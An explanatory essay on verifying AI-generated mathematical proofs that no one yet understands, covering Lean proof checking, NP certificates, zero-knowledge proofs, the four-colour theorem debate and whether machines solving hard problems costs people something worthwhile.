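# Checking an AI's answer without understanding it, and whether hard puzzles should be left to people

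## Two questions raised by answers nobody can follow

During 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and nobody can yet explain some of the solutions. The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was written as computer code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checks it, certified it within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" in the proof and looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas" in it.

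The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that for most of the history of mathematics, proving a theorem required a grasp of the ideas that make it true. One exception came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, by having a computer work through 1,936 configurations. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) counts this among the first cases in which a result was verified without being understood. By September 2026 such cases were becoming common. A post on the theory blog Computational Complexity (2026) described mathematicians using machine-checked code as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow.

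On 20 May OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. AI had also produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra by July, when the mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation of it. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow, in September, and on 6 October it released hundreds of results at once in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By 19 October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and on 20 November Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this period the craziest six months in the history of mathematics.

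### Checking and understanding

Checking, or verification, means using a fixed test to establish that an answer is correct, whether or not the checker knows why. Anyone who knows the digits from one to nine can check a finished Sudoku by confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. The result doesn't depend on who filled in the grid or how. Mathematicians now do something similar with proofs. They write them, or have an AI write them, in Lean, a programming language in which a small program tests every step against stated rules. De Toffoli and Duede note that a machine can check such proofs "without recourse to intelligibility".

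Not every machine answer comes with such a test. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate. The rest needed a human reader, or still need one.

Understanding an answer means grasping why it is correct, well enough to explain it and to use its ideas elsewhere. A person who understands a Sudoku solution can say why the corner square had to be a 7, and will use the same reasoning on tomorrow's grid. Understanding comes in degrees and varies from person to person, while a test is either passed or failed. It is therefore easy to say when a proof has passed its check, but hard to say when mathematicians have understood it.

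A person can easily check a proof without understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs that OpenAI supplied in October and checking that they were internally consistent, and he says he did not understand any of them. He didn't need to, because his tools would have caught a false step even in a field he had never heard of.

An opaque solution is an answer whose reasons no person can yet follow, even if the answer is certainly correct. A solution can be opaque in November and clear by the following summer, and several people had begun writing explanations of the Riemann proof before the month was out. Most published mathematics is not opaque in this sense, because although most people cannot follow it, they could in principle ask someone who can.

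In August, three months before the case arose, Tao (2026) anticipated it in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He distinguished between generating a proof, verifying it, and making it understood. AI had greatly sped up the first two, he wrote, and mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain.

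### What "not understood" can mean

People who say nobody understands an AI's answer may mean any of three things, and in much of the public argument people switch between them.

They may mean that nobody knows how the answer was found. Someone might look at the word "carthorse" and at once say "orchestra" with no idea how she did it, yet anybody can check her answer by matching up the letters. Tao calls current AI tools "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", above all the commercial ones, whose workings are company secrets. The October release supports his point. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published its prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. A hidden search does not make a proof wrong, or even unclear, but mathematicians learn from one another's false starts as well as from their finished arguments, and readers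 of the other proofs cannot see any false starts.

They may mean instead that nobody knows why the answer is true. For example, the tenants of an old house may all know that the front door opens only if you lift the handle while turning the key. They know how the trick was discovered, can describe it in one sentence, and test it every evening, but none of them can say why the lock works that way. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had this sense in mind when he said of the Riemann hypothesis, in a remark McBurnett quotes, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

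Buzzard's remark depends on what mathematicians mean by a reason for a theorem. They want the idea that makes the theorem work, which they could tell a colleague over lunch and then try on a different problem. A formal proof gives a reason for every line, and a computer had just confirmed all of them, but those reasons together do not give mathematicians that idea.

The third possible meaning is that the argument is too long for one person to read. It is like the count in a national election, where every ballot is legible, the counting rule is simple, and everybody understands why the winner won, but no one person could count all the votes. Proofs reached this size well before 2026. Yu and Jia cite a 2016 result about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers that form the sides of a right-angled triangle) whose certificate, the data that lets a computer confirm it, filled about 200 terabytes. They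 also estimate the reading time for the classification of the finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra that mathematicians are now putting into a computer's language. The finished version should take billions of elementary steps. Even at a thousand steps an hour, one reader would need centuries.

People can still learn from a long proof why a result is true. The classification fills about ten thousand printed pages, yet mathematicians can summarise it, because a long human proof usually breaks up into lemmas (smaller results proved along the way) and a few main insights. Yu and Jia suspect that many machine proofs have no such structure, so a summary would have to leave out steps on which the whole proof depends. If they are right, long AI proofs will tend not to show people why the result is true, as happened with the Riemann proof, which ran to 17 million lines that no human had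 read through. This is a guess, but people can test it by trying to shorten such proofs.

The dispute over opaque solutions is mostly about the lack of an explanation for why the answer is correct. Few mathematicians would reject a clear proof because the model's working notes were secret, and a long proof troubles them much less if it comes with a good overview.

### Puzzles, and the two questions

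Some of the unease about the year's results is about who solved the problems, not whether anyone can follow the results. That unease also arises for problems outside research mathematics. Here, a puzzle is any hard problem that people value working on, such as a Sudoku, a chess study or a research conjecture. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) also uses the word, introducing the hypothesis as the most famous unsolved puzzle in mathematics.

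Puzzles differ enormously in what their answers are worth. The answer to a Sudoku is worth nothing, and people throw it away with the newspaper. The answer to the Riemann hypothesis is worth a great deal, since, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin by assuming it is true. What the two have in common is that people want to do the working themselves. Reconciling a warehouse's invoices can be harder than a Sudoku, but hardly anybody would feel robbed if a machine took it over, so it does not count as a puzzle here. (An accountant who loved the work might disagree. Whether something is a puzzle depends on people and what they care about, and not only on the problem.)

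This leaves two questions.

1. Is a checked answer that nobody understands good enough?
2. Is something lost when a machine solves what people would have solved?

The first question is whether the answer is good enough, which depends on what it is for. Someone whose own theorem began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" can drop the "if" once a proof of the hypothesis passes the check, but someone who hoped to learn new mathematics from the proof gains very little from the check alone. Tao told an interviewer in March, in a passage Williams quotes, that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. Yu and Jia describe the two extreme positions. Their sceptical traditionalist denies that an argument is a proof if no human mind can understand its logic, while their accelerationist is happy to let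 the machines lead and expects new intuitions to come later.

The second question is what people would have gained from solving a problem themselves, and whether they lose anything worth having when AI does that work instead. This is separate from who deserves credit. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute was still deciding whether to award its million-dollar prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis to a proof found with AI. The institute's decision would not settle whether mathematicians had lost anything worth having.

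It is also not always safe to assume that people "would have solved" a puzzle without the machine. The assumption is safe for a Sudoku, but nobody knows whether it holds for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to solve for more than a century and a half. If they would have kept failing, they lost the chance of a solution and the work of looking for it, but not a solution itself. Whether that chance and that work are worth much is part of the second question.

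### Why one answer does not settle the other

Each question can get a yes or a no, which makes four combinations, and none of them is incoherent.

One view is that a checked answer is enough, and that nothing of value is lost when nobody can follow it. The accelerationist Yu and Jia describe comes close to this view, arguing that technique has often run ahead of understanding without any harm, as calculus did for more than a century before mathematicians gave it rigorous foundations.

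One can also accept the answer and still mourn. Yates, a mathematician, takes the Riemann proof as confirming an enormous body of earlier work, and he considers the matter settled without further explanation. But he compares the news to waking up and finding that a mountain you have always seen from your bedroom window has vanished.

De Toffoli and Duede come nearest to the opposite pair of views. They doubt that an argument nobody can follow gives mathematicians what they want from a proof, and they conclude in their article's introduction that mathematics "is not under threat after all". But they take seriously young mathematicians' worry that there may be no work for them, so their reassurance is more about the discipline than about anyone's career.

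Tao gives the more pessimistic answer to both questions. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after a formal check. In an October interview that McBurnett quotes, he said that "some things are being lost", referring to the lone mathematician who works for years on one great problem. He also said that exciting new things were becoming possible, so he was not claiming that the loss outweighs the gain.

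The same facts can bear on both questions, which makes them look more closely tied than they are. When an AI produces an opaque proof, people still have a lot of work to do explaining it, and someone who finds that work as rewarding as the original problem may conclude that they have lost little. If the AI also writes the explanation, it takes that work away too. Better explanations from AI would therefore reduce the worry about accepting answers nobody understands, but they might well add to the worry that AI is taking rewarding work from people.

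Either question can come up without the other. Suppose a computer produces a delivery schedule for ten thousand parcels, along with a certificate that no cheaper schedule exists, but nobody can see why this schedule is the best. The firm may reasonably wonder whether the certificate is enough, but nobody had been looking forward to working out the schedule by hand. A Sudoku with its solution printed on the back page raises only the other question. The solution is easy to understand, but a reader who sees it too early has still had the puzzle spoiled.

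Research mathematics already has a case of the second sort. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this AI proof, unlike most of the year's results, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The first question no longer arises for this theorem, because the proof has been both checked and understood. But a number theorist who had hoped to prove the theorem can now only read the proof, however clear it is.

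## How an answer can be checked without being understood

The simplest way to check an answer is to put it back into the problem and see whether it fits. That works for a Sudoku and for some research problems. Other answers need extra data, a formal proof, or a conversation between the person who has the answer and the person who doubts it.

### Putting the answer back into the problem

A finished Sudoku has nine rows, nine columns and nine three-by-three boxes, and each of these 27 groups must contain every digit from 1 to 9. Checking it means going through the groups one at a time and making sure that the solver has not changed the digits printed at the start. The 27 tests are the same for an easy puzzle and a hard one. Checking only the rows and columns is not enough, because someone could write 1 to 9 across the top row and start each later row one digit further on, so that the second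 row runs from 2 to 9 and ends with 1. All 18 rows and columns would pass, but the top-left box would contain three 3s.

The same kind of check once settled a question that had stood for almost two centuries. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for any power n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. If he was right, no four fifth powers could add up to a fifth power. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, published four that do:

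27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The terms on the left are 14,348,907, then 4,182,119,424, then 16,105,100,000, then 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is also 144⁵, so Euler was wrong. A patient schoolchild could confirm it with pencil and paper. (Anyone can confirm the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by substitution too.)

Lander and Parkin found the equation by a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its day. The arithmetic doesn't show why these four numbers work when nearby ones fail, or how to find another set. A 1970 paper on computers in mathematics includes the complaint that the result "does not contribute to the conceptual framework of mathematical activity".

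Readers' notes to the online copy of Lander and Parkin's paper describe how Noam Elkies found, in 1986, three fourth powers that add up to a fourth power. The smallest example he gave was 2682440⁴ + 15365639⁴ + 18796760⁴ = 20615673⁴. Elkies had tied the problem to an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which one suitable point leads to infinitely many others, each of which yields a new counterexample. His equation therefore came with an explanation and a method, but checking it by substitution takes the same sort of arithmetic as before and doesn't use the explanation.

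The 1970 paper also misprinted the equation, with 85 in place of 84. In *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, Hayes (2014) describes typing the misprinted numbers into a computer and finding that the two sides differed by 254,933,701. That showed the equation was false, but not why. Later he noticed that 27, 85 and 133 are all odd, so the four powers must add up to an odd number, while 144⁵ is even. This explains why the equation is false, and it also rules out every other equation of this form with three odd numbers on one side and an even number on the other.

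Lander and Parkin also said in their note that their equation was the smallest of its kind, which cannot be checked by substitution. Confirming it requires ruling out every smaller candidate by trying about 18 million sets of four numbers.

### Certificates, and why "no" is harder than "yes"

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it. When Hayes repeated the search on a laptop, with numbers below 150, his program had up to 21 million sets of four to go through and took about 30 seconds. Checking the result takes five fifth powers and one addition. This search was short, but for many problems the search grows enormously as the problem gets bigger, while the check stays quick.

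Suppose a school wants to fit 50 exams into three sessions. In 100 pairs of exams, the two exams have a student in common and so cannot share a session. To check a proposed timetable, the school makes sure that the exams in each of these pairs are in different sessions. To find a timetable by brute force, it might have to try 3⁵⁰ arrangements, or about 7 × 10²³. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would take about 23 million years. Better programs skip most of the arrangements and usually finish quickly, but nobody knows a method that is quick for every set of exams.

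Mathematicians draw this problem as a graph, which is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Each dot is an exam, each line (or edge) is a clash between two exams, and each of three colours is a session. The task, called three-colouring, is to colour the dots so that no edge has the same colour at both ends.

A finished timetable is a certificate for the answer "yes, three sessions are enough". NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every true "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, call these certificates "short proofs of membership". Here, "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. Checking a completed Sudoku with 100 rows and 100 columns would take 300 tests on 100 numbers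 each, which is well within the limit.

The definition does not require that anybody can find the certificate quickly. Questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate make up a class called P, which seems to be smaller than NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that every question with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Most specialists expect that they are not the same, but the problem is still open. Any question in NP can be converted into a question about three-colouring some graph. A method that was quick for every exam timetable would therefore be quick for all of NP, including the question of whether a given theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines.

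If the exams do not fit, there is no timetable to check, so a computer that reports "impossible" must give some other evidence. Sometimes a small part of the problem is enough. If four of the exams all clash with one another, they need four sessions, and anyone can confirm this by checking six clashes. But some sets of exams contain no such group and are still impossible, because many clashes together rule out every timetable. An answer of "impossible" is a claim about all 7 × 10²³ timetables, while a single working timetable is enough to show that the exams fit. Nobody knows a form of certificate that stays short for every impossible set of exams, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

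The 2016 result about Pythagorean triples shows how large the difference can be. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 upwards in two colours so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824, and the certificate is a list of 7,824 colours, which would fit on a few pages. Adding 7,825 makes the task impossible, and the certificate for that filled about 200 terabytes.

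### How a computer checks a formal proof

Most theorems are about infinitely many cases, so no list of examples can establish them. For these, the certificate is a formal proof, which starts from axioms (statements accepted without proof) and derives new statements from old ones by fixed rules. Lean has three official axioms, one of which lets two statements count as equal if each implies the other. Proofs rely mostly on the rules, and there are few of them. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* fits the core rules into a single figure with fewer than twenty entries, and treats definitions such as that of the whole numbers as an extension.

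The program that applies the rules is called the kernel. It sorts everything into types. The number 3, for instance, has the type "natural number". In Lean a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is anything that has that type. The kernel can therefore check a proof mechanically, by checking that it has the right type.

The following three-line proof, adapted from an example in *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows that if P is true and Q is true, then "P and Q" is true.

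```
theorem both : ∀ P Q : Prop, P → Q → P ∧ Q := by
  intro P Q hp hq
  exact ⟨hp, hq⟩
```

The top line gives the theorem a name and states it. The symbol ∀ means "for all", the arrow means "if ... then", and ∧ means "and". The other two lines are instructions for building the proof: take any statements P and Q, let hp be a proof of P and hq a proof of Q, and put the two together. Lean carries out the instructions and produces a single expression:

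```
fun P Q hp hq => And.intro hp hq
```

This expression is what the kernel checks, as follows.

1. It confirms that no earlier theorem has the name "both", and that the top line is a proper statement with no undefined symbols.
2. It looks up hp and hq. They have the types P and Q, since one is a proof of P and the other a proof of Q.
3. It looks up And.intro, which takes a proof of one statement and a proof of another and returns a proof of the two joined by "and". Both inputs fit, so the result has the type P ∧ Q.
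4. It works out the type of the whole expression, which takes P, Q and their proofs as inputs and returns a proof of P ∧ Q. That type is ∀ P Q : Prop, P → Q → P ∧ Q.
5. It compares this type with the top line. They match, and the kernel accepts the theorem.

If the two parts in the last line of the proof were swapped, the expression would have the type Q ∧ P, and the comparison would fail. "Q and P" is obviously true whenever "P and Q" is, but the two are different types, so a proof of one is not a proof of the other until someone adds the step between them.

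*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes this final comparison as the place "where the rubber meets the road". The kernel may have to calculate as well as compare symbols, for example to establish that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. It checks a long proof using the same kinds of steps as it uses for this one.

That is why the checker can be small when the proof is huge. A chess arbiter who knows how the pieces move can confirm that every move was legal in a game of 20 moves or 200, without being good at chess. Finding a proof may take an enormous AI model and weeks of computing, but the model's output is an expression in the kernel's language, so nobody has to trust the model or even know which one it was. Specialists call this the de Bruijn criterion. It means that "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search", in the wording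 that *Type Checking in Lean 4* borrows from the computer scientist Adam Chlipala.

A checker's size depends on how much of Lean it covers. Wang and colleagues wrote one in about 100 lines, but it handles only a simplified version of the language. For the full language, one contributor to *Trusted codebase size*, a Lean forum discussion started by Dvořák (2025), put the official kernel at roughly 20,000 lines and checkers written by outsiders at 6,000 to 8,000. He warned that some of this might be wrong. Even 20,000 lines is a small fraction of the 17 million in the Riemann proof.

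A checker is also small enough for other people to rewrite from scratch, and many have. *Lean Kernel Arena*, a public site that tests these programs against one another, lists 36 checkers and versions of checkers, including one in COBOL, a business language from around 1960. Not all of them pass every test. The largest test is Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems, at 5.9 gigabytes. The official checker takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check it, and the fastest takes 63 seconds. Several independent checkers also protect against a mistake in any one of them, and Carneiro found and fixed a mistake in Lean's own kernel while writing his own checker.

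### Becoming convinced and learning nothing else

A person can at least start reading a Lean proof, but a check can work even when there is nothing to read. In an interactive proof, a checker who doubts a claim asks the prover, who has the answer, questions that the prover could not keep answering correctly if the claim were false.

Suppose a friend says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola. You flip a coin to choose one, pour a glass of it out of her sight, and ask her which it is. If she can't tell, she will be right about half the time, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row would therefore convince you that the colas taste different, even if you still had no idea what the difference is.

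Goldreich and colleagues use the same trick on a "no" that has no known short proof. The prover claims that two graphs are different, rather than one graph drawn in two ways. The checker secretly picks one of them, scrambles the names of its dots, and asks the prover which graph it came from. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the graphs are different, but can only guess if they are the same, because the scrambled copy could equally have come from either.

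Their best-known protocol goes further by convincing the checker that a solution exists without revealing anything about it. Suppose a company has found a timetable for the school's 50 exams and wants to prove this before the school pays. The company and the school repeat the following steps many times.

1. The company shuffles the names of the three sessions at random, so that everything in the morning might move to the evening, say. It writes each exam's session on a slip of paper, locks each slip in a box marked with the exam's name, and gives the school the 50 boxes without the keys.
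2. The school picks one of the 100 clashing pairs at random.
3. The company hands over the keys to those two boxes.
4. The school opens them. If both slips name the same session, the company has failed. If they name different sessions, the company prepares a fresh set of boxes and the next round begins.

A company with a real timetable passes every round. If no timetable exists, at least one clashing pair must have the same session on both slips, whatever the company puts in the boxes. The company has to lock the boxes before it knows which pair the school will pick, so the school has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching it in each round.

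With m edges and k rounds, a cheat goes undetected with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. Here m is 100, so the limit is about 37% after 100 rounds and 0.00004, or one in 23,000, after 1,000 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues specify m² rounds, which would be 10,000 for the school and would make the chance smaller than one in 10⁴³. The chance never reaches zero, so the school gets overwhelming evidence rather than a proof in the usual sense.

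In each round, the school sees only two different session names in a random order. It could have produced these itself by picking a clashing pair and writing any two different sessions beside it. This is the idea behind the formal definition, under which a proof is zero-knowledge if anything the checker could efficiently work out after the conversation, she could also have efficiently worked out if someone she trusted had simply told her the claim was true. The company has to reshuffle the session names every round, because otherwise the school could write down what it saw each time and would soon have the whole timetable.

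A record of the conversation proves nothing to anyone else, such as a second school, because the first school could have made it up.

On a computer, encryption replaces the boxes, so the method depends on the assumption that secure encryption exists. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, every question in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, because every such question can be converted into one about three-colouring. A mathematician could therefore, in principle, convince other people that she had a Lean proof of a famous conjecture without showing them any of it.

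This already works for small theorems. In *zkPi*, Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built a system that takes a Lean proof and produces a message short enough to fit in the margin of a book. Anyone can check the message without any back-and-forth with the sender, and it reveals almost nothing about the proof except which basic definitions the proof uses. Given four and a half minutes per theorem, the system handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib.

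Keeping the proof secret takes much more computing time. Wang and colleagues tried a different system on the theorem that n + m = m + n. Lean can check the ordinary proof, a 61-kilobyte file, in 2.6 milliseconds. The zero-knowledge version was only 4 kilobytes, but it took 16 minutes to produce and 276 milliseconds to check. At present there is little reason to use a zero-knowledge proof unless the ordinary proof has to stay secret.

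By March 2026, Google researchers had designed quantum circuits, which are programs for a quantum computer, that would break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that the company published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed so that defenders could prepare, but kept the circuits secret to avoid helping attackers.

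The circuits stayed secret for two months. Gidney, who had found the key improvement, describes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) how André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published circuits that needed similar resources and were slightly better in one respect. Schrottenloher had worked out the main ideas from the group's earlier papers. Gidney thinks such secrets will usually be short-lived, partly because in some cases "just knowing a solution exists is enough to solve the problem". The proof revealed nothing about the circuits, but once other researchers knew the claim was true, they knew where to look. So even a completely opaque answer can help people towards an explanation, if only by showing that the search is worthwhile.

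### Form and reasons

What all these checks have in common is that they test the form of an answer and never the reasons for it. Sudoku solvers look for repeated digits, and the school looks for clashing exams in the same session. In each case somebody has fixed a rule in advance for what a correct answer must look like, and the rule does not mention why the answer is correct. (Many problems outside mathematics have no such rule.)

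Even though a formal proof consists entirely of justified steps, the kernel checks only that the types fit, as it did with P and Q. It checks a brilliant idea and a pointless detour in the same way. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example of 17 + 18 = 35 in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. He says Lean will certify it just as it would anything else, and mathematicians have to decide whether it is interesting.

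In Lean, later work doesn't depend on how a theorem was proved. A rule in Carneiro's figure, called proof irrelevance, makes any two proofs of the same statement equal. A theorem may have a one-page proof that students learn from and a million-line proof that nobody has read. Once the kernel has accepted both, any later proof that relies on the theorem can use either one.

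## The view that a checked answer is enough

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks mathematicians should be glad to build on machine proofs that have passed a formal check. He argued this in September 2026, days after 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration criticising AI companies' approach to the subject. His reply is the first of the two in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

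Nguyen agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he argues that mathematicians have never understood everything they use. They routinely rely on theorems they "haven't fully digested", and even an expert's understanding is selective. It is also relative, because there is no single standard for having understood something. A number theorist who needs a theorem from geometry for one line of her proof may never read the paper that proves it. On this view, she can use a theorem proved by a machine in the same way.

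She can ask the geometer about the proof, though, and nobody can yet answer her questions about an opaque one. Those answers would help her adapt the method to a problem of her own. If she needs only the theorem, she can do without them, and a passed check may well be a better reason to rely on it than a colleague's word.

Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Nature is full of things that nobody fully understands. Many mathematicians are Platonists, who believe that mathematical facts are true whether or not anyone understands them. He thinks these mathematicians should welcome a machine that finds and confirms such facts. Their belief gives them a reason to value an opaque proof, but not as highly as a clear one.

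The computer scientist Marijn Heule gives a more practical reason in *Everything's Bigger in Texas "The Largest Math Proof Ever"*. He imagines two designs for a critical system, such as railway signals. A computer can prove that the first is safe, but no available method can prove that the second is. Anyone would choose the first, even without knowing why it is safe.

Nguyen expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and he thinks this could be useful because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding. He also compares famous open problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge but which people with no expertise can now do using satellite navigation. If those problems turn out to be easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery. The longitude comparison fits the loss of skills better than it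 fits answers people can't understand, since engineers understand satellite navigation.

### Proofs that nobody had read through

Nguyen describes AI as the next chapter in a long history, and mathematicians had accepted proofs that no one could read in full well before 2026. One example is Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ.

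1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest one.
2. Show that any such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list.
3. Show that the smallest such map cannot contain any arrangement on the list. If it did, one could shrink the map at that spot, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original with four as well.

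The second and third steps contradict each other, so no map needs five colours. Alfred Kempe had tried this plan in 1879 with only four cases, but his proof was wrong. Appel and Haken needed nearly two thousand cases, and they left the third step to a computer. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes their description of the result: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages of almost 2,500 diagrams, 400 pages on microfiche, and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

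Appel and Haken wrote that mathematicians who had not followed their work on the four-color theorem were "rather dismayed" by the proof. In a recollection that appears in Secco and Pereira's *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), Appel said the audience split by age when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley in 1977. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe a proof that had 700 pages of hand calculation.

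The view of the under-forties prevailed. *What is a Theorem?* (2017) reports that mathematicians now universally regard the result as a theorem and accept that others may cite it as one. They accepted it without a proof that a person could check unaided, and they still don't have one. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that a new proof has given mathematicians important insights into graphs, but that proof, published in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), also relies on computer programs. Some experts still hope for a short proof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026).

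A much easier colouring problem gives an idea of the reasoning in the 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples, which is far longer. The task is to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c is all one colour, where a and b may be the same number. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. That makes 4 red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and it makes 3 blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it cannot be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Starting with 1 as blue fails in the same way, so the task is impossible.

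The 7,825 numbers in the Pythagorean problem can be coloured in 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways, a number with 2,356 digits. The computer used chains of forced choices like this one to cut these down to about 2⁴⁰ cases, or roughly a trillion. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) report in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the search took about two days on 800 processor cores. They compressed the proof, which took up almost 200 terabytes, into a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it. Heule adds that three checking programs, each formally proved correct, have since confirmed the result.

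Heule thinks many problems probably have no short proof, though people who dislike such long proofs tend to assume that a short one exists and nobody has found it yet. He thinks the Pythagorean problem may have no proof shorter than a terabyte. *The Science of Brute Force* calls truths "alien" if they are short to state but have only very long proofs. Yu and Jia cite results in logic which show that, within a given system of rules, some true statements have long proofs that cannot be substantially shortened. If the Pythagorean result is of this kind, anyone who insists on a proof they can read will never know the answer. But it is hard to tell in advance whether a shorter proof exists. A computer settled one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem with a proof of about a gigabyte, and an ordinary mathematical proof of the general result came later.

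Mathematicians have also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that no one person can hold in mind. The difficulty comes from its being spread across many people's papers, not from the use of computers. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, note that even the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors. They accept it because they expect that experts could fix every error without substantial new mathematics. A Lean proof has passed a stricter test. But somebody wrote and understood each part of the classification, so the understanding exists, though it is spread over many people.

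### Tymoczko's objection

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof was not a proof in the traditional sense, because "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT" (the four-colour theorem). He held that a proof should be surveyable, which Tanswell and Berg define as meaning that a rational person can understand, review and verify it as a whole. Nobody could do that with the four-colour proof in a lifetime.

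He concluded that the computer run filled a gap in the argument, as an experiment might. People trust the run because they believe the machine works and the program has no mistakes, and they learn this from experience, as they learn to trust a thermometer. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes a demanding rule from Oscar Lanford, who relied on computers in his own proofs, that anyone using a computer in a proof must understand how the machine rounds numbers and even how its operating system shares out time.

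Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and a posteriori if it rests partly on experience. Tymoczko accepted that mathematicians knew the four-colour theorem, but he thought it was the first theorem they knew only a posteriori. He also thought they could no longer claim more certainty than is possible in natural science.

Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko uses "survey" sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the whole argument. The computer made it impossible for a person to check every step of the four-colour proof, but mathematicians could still take in much of the overall argument. They knew why a complete list of impossible arrangements would settle the question.

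### The replies

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of checking it. He argued that if a good mathematician writes a proof too hard for a reader to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a proof that only a computer can follow. Someone may reasonably worry that the computer's proof contains a mistake, but that worry is about whether the proof is correct, not whether it counts as a proof.

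Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer introduced an empirical element but denied that this was new, because anyone who adds up a long column of figures by hand also trusts that she made no mistake. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only a posteriori, but held that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Swart (1980) held instead that all mathematical truths are a priori however people reach them, though he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

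Prawitz's answer is enough to support Nguyen's view. A number theorist who wants to use the four-colour theorem needs to know that it is true, but whether philosophers call that knowledge empirical makes little difference to her work.

Tyler Burge tried in 1998 to show that knowledge gained from a computer proof is not empirical at all, by comparing the computer to memory. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician remembers that she established a lemma that morning, and she carries on without testing her memory first or citing it in the paper as evidence. Her theorem rests on the reasoning she remembers, and she may rely on her memory unless she has reason to doubt it.

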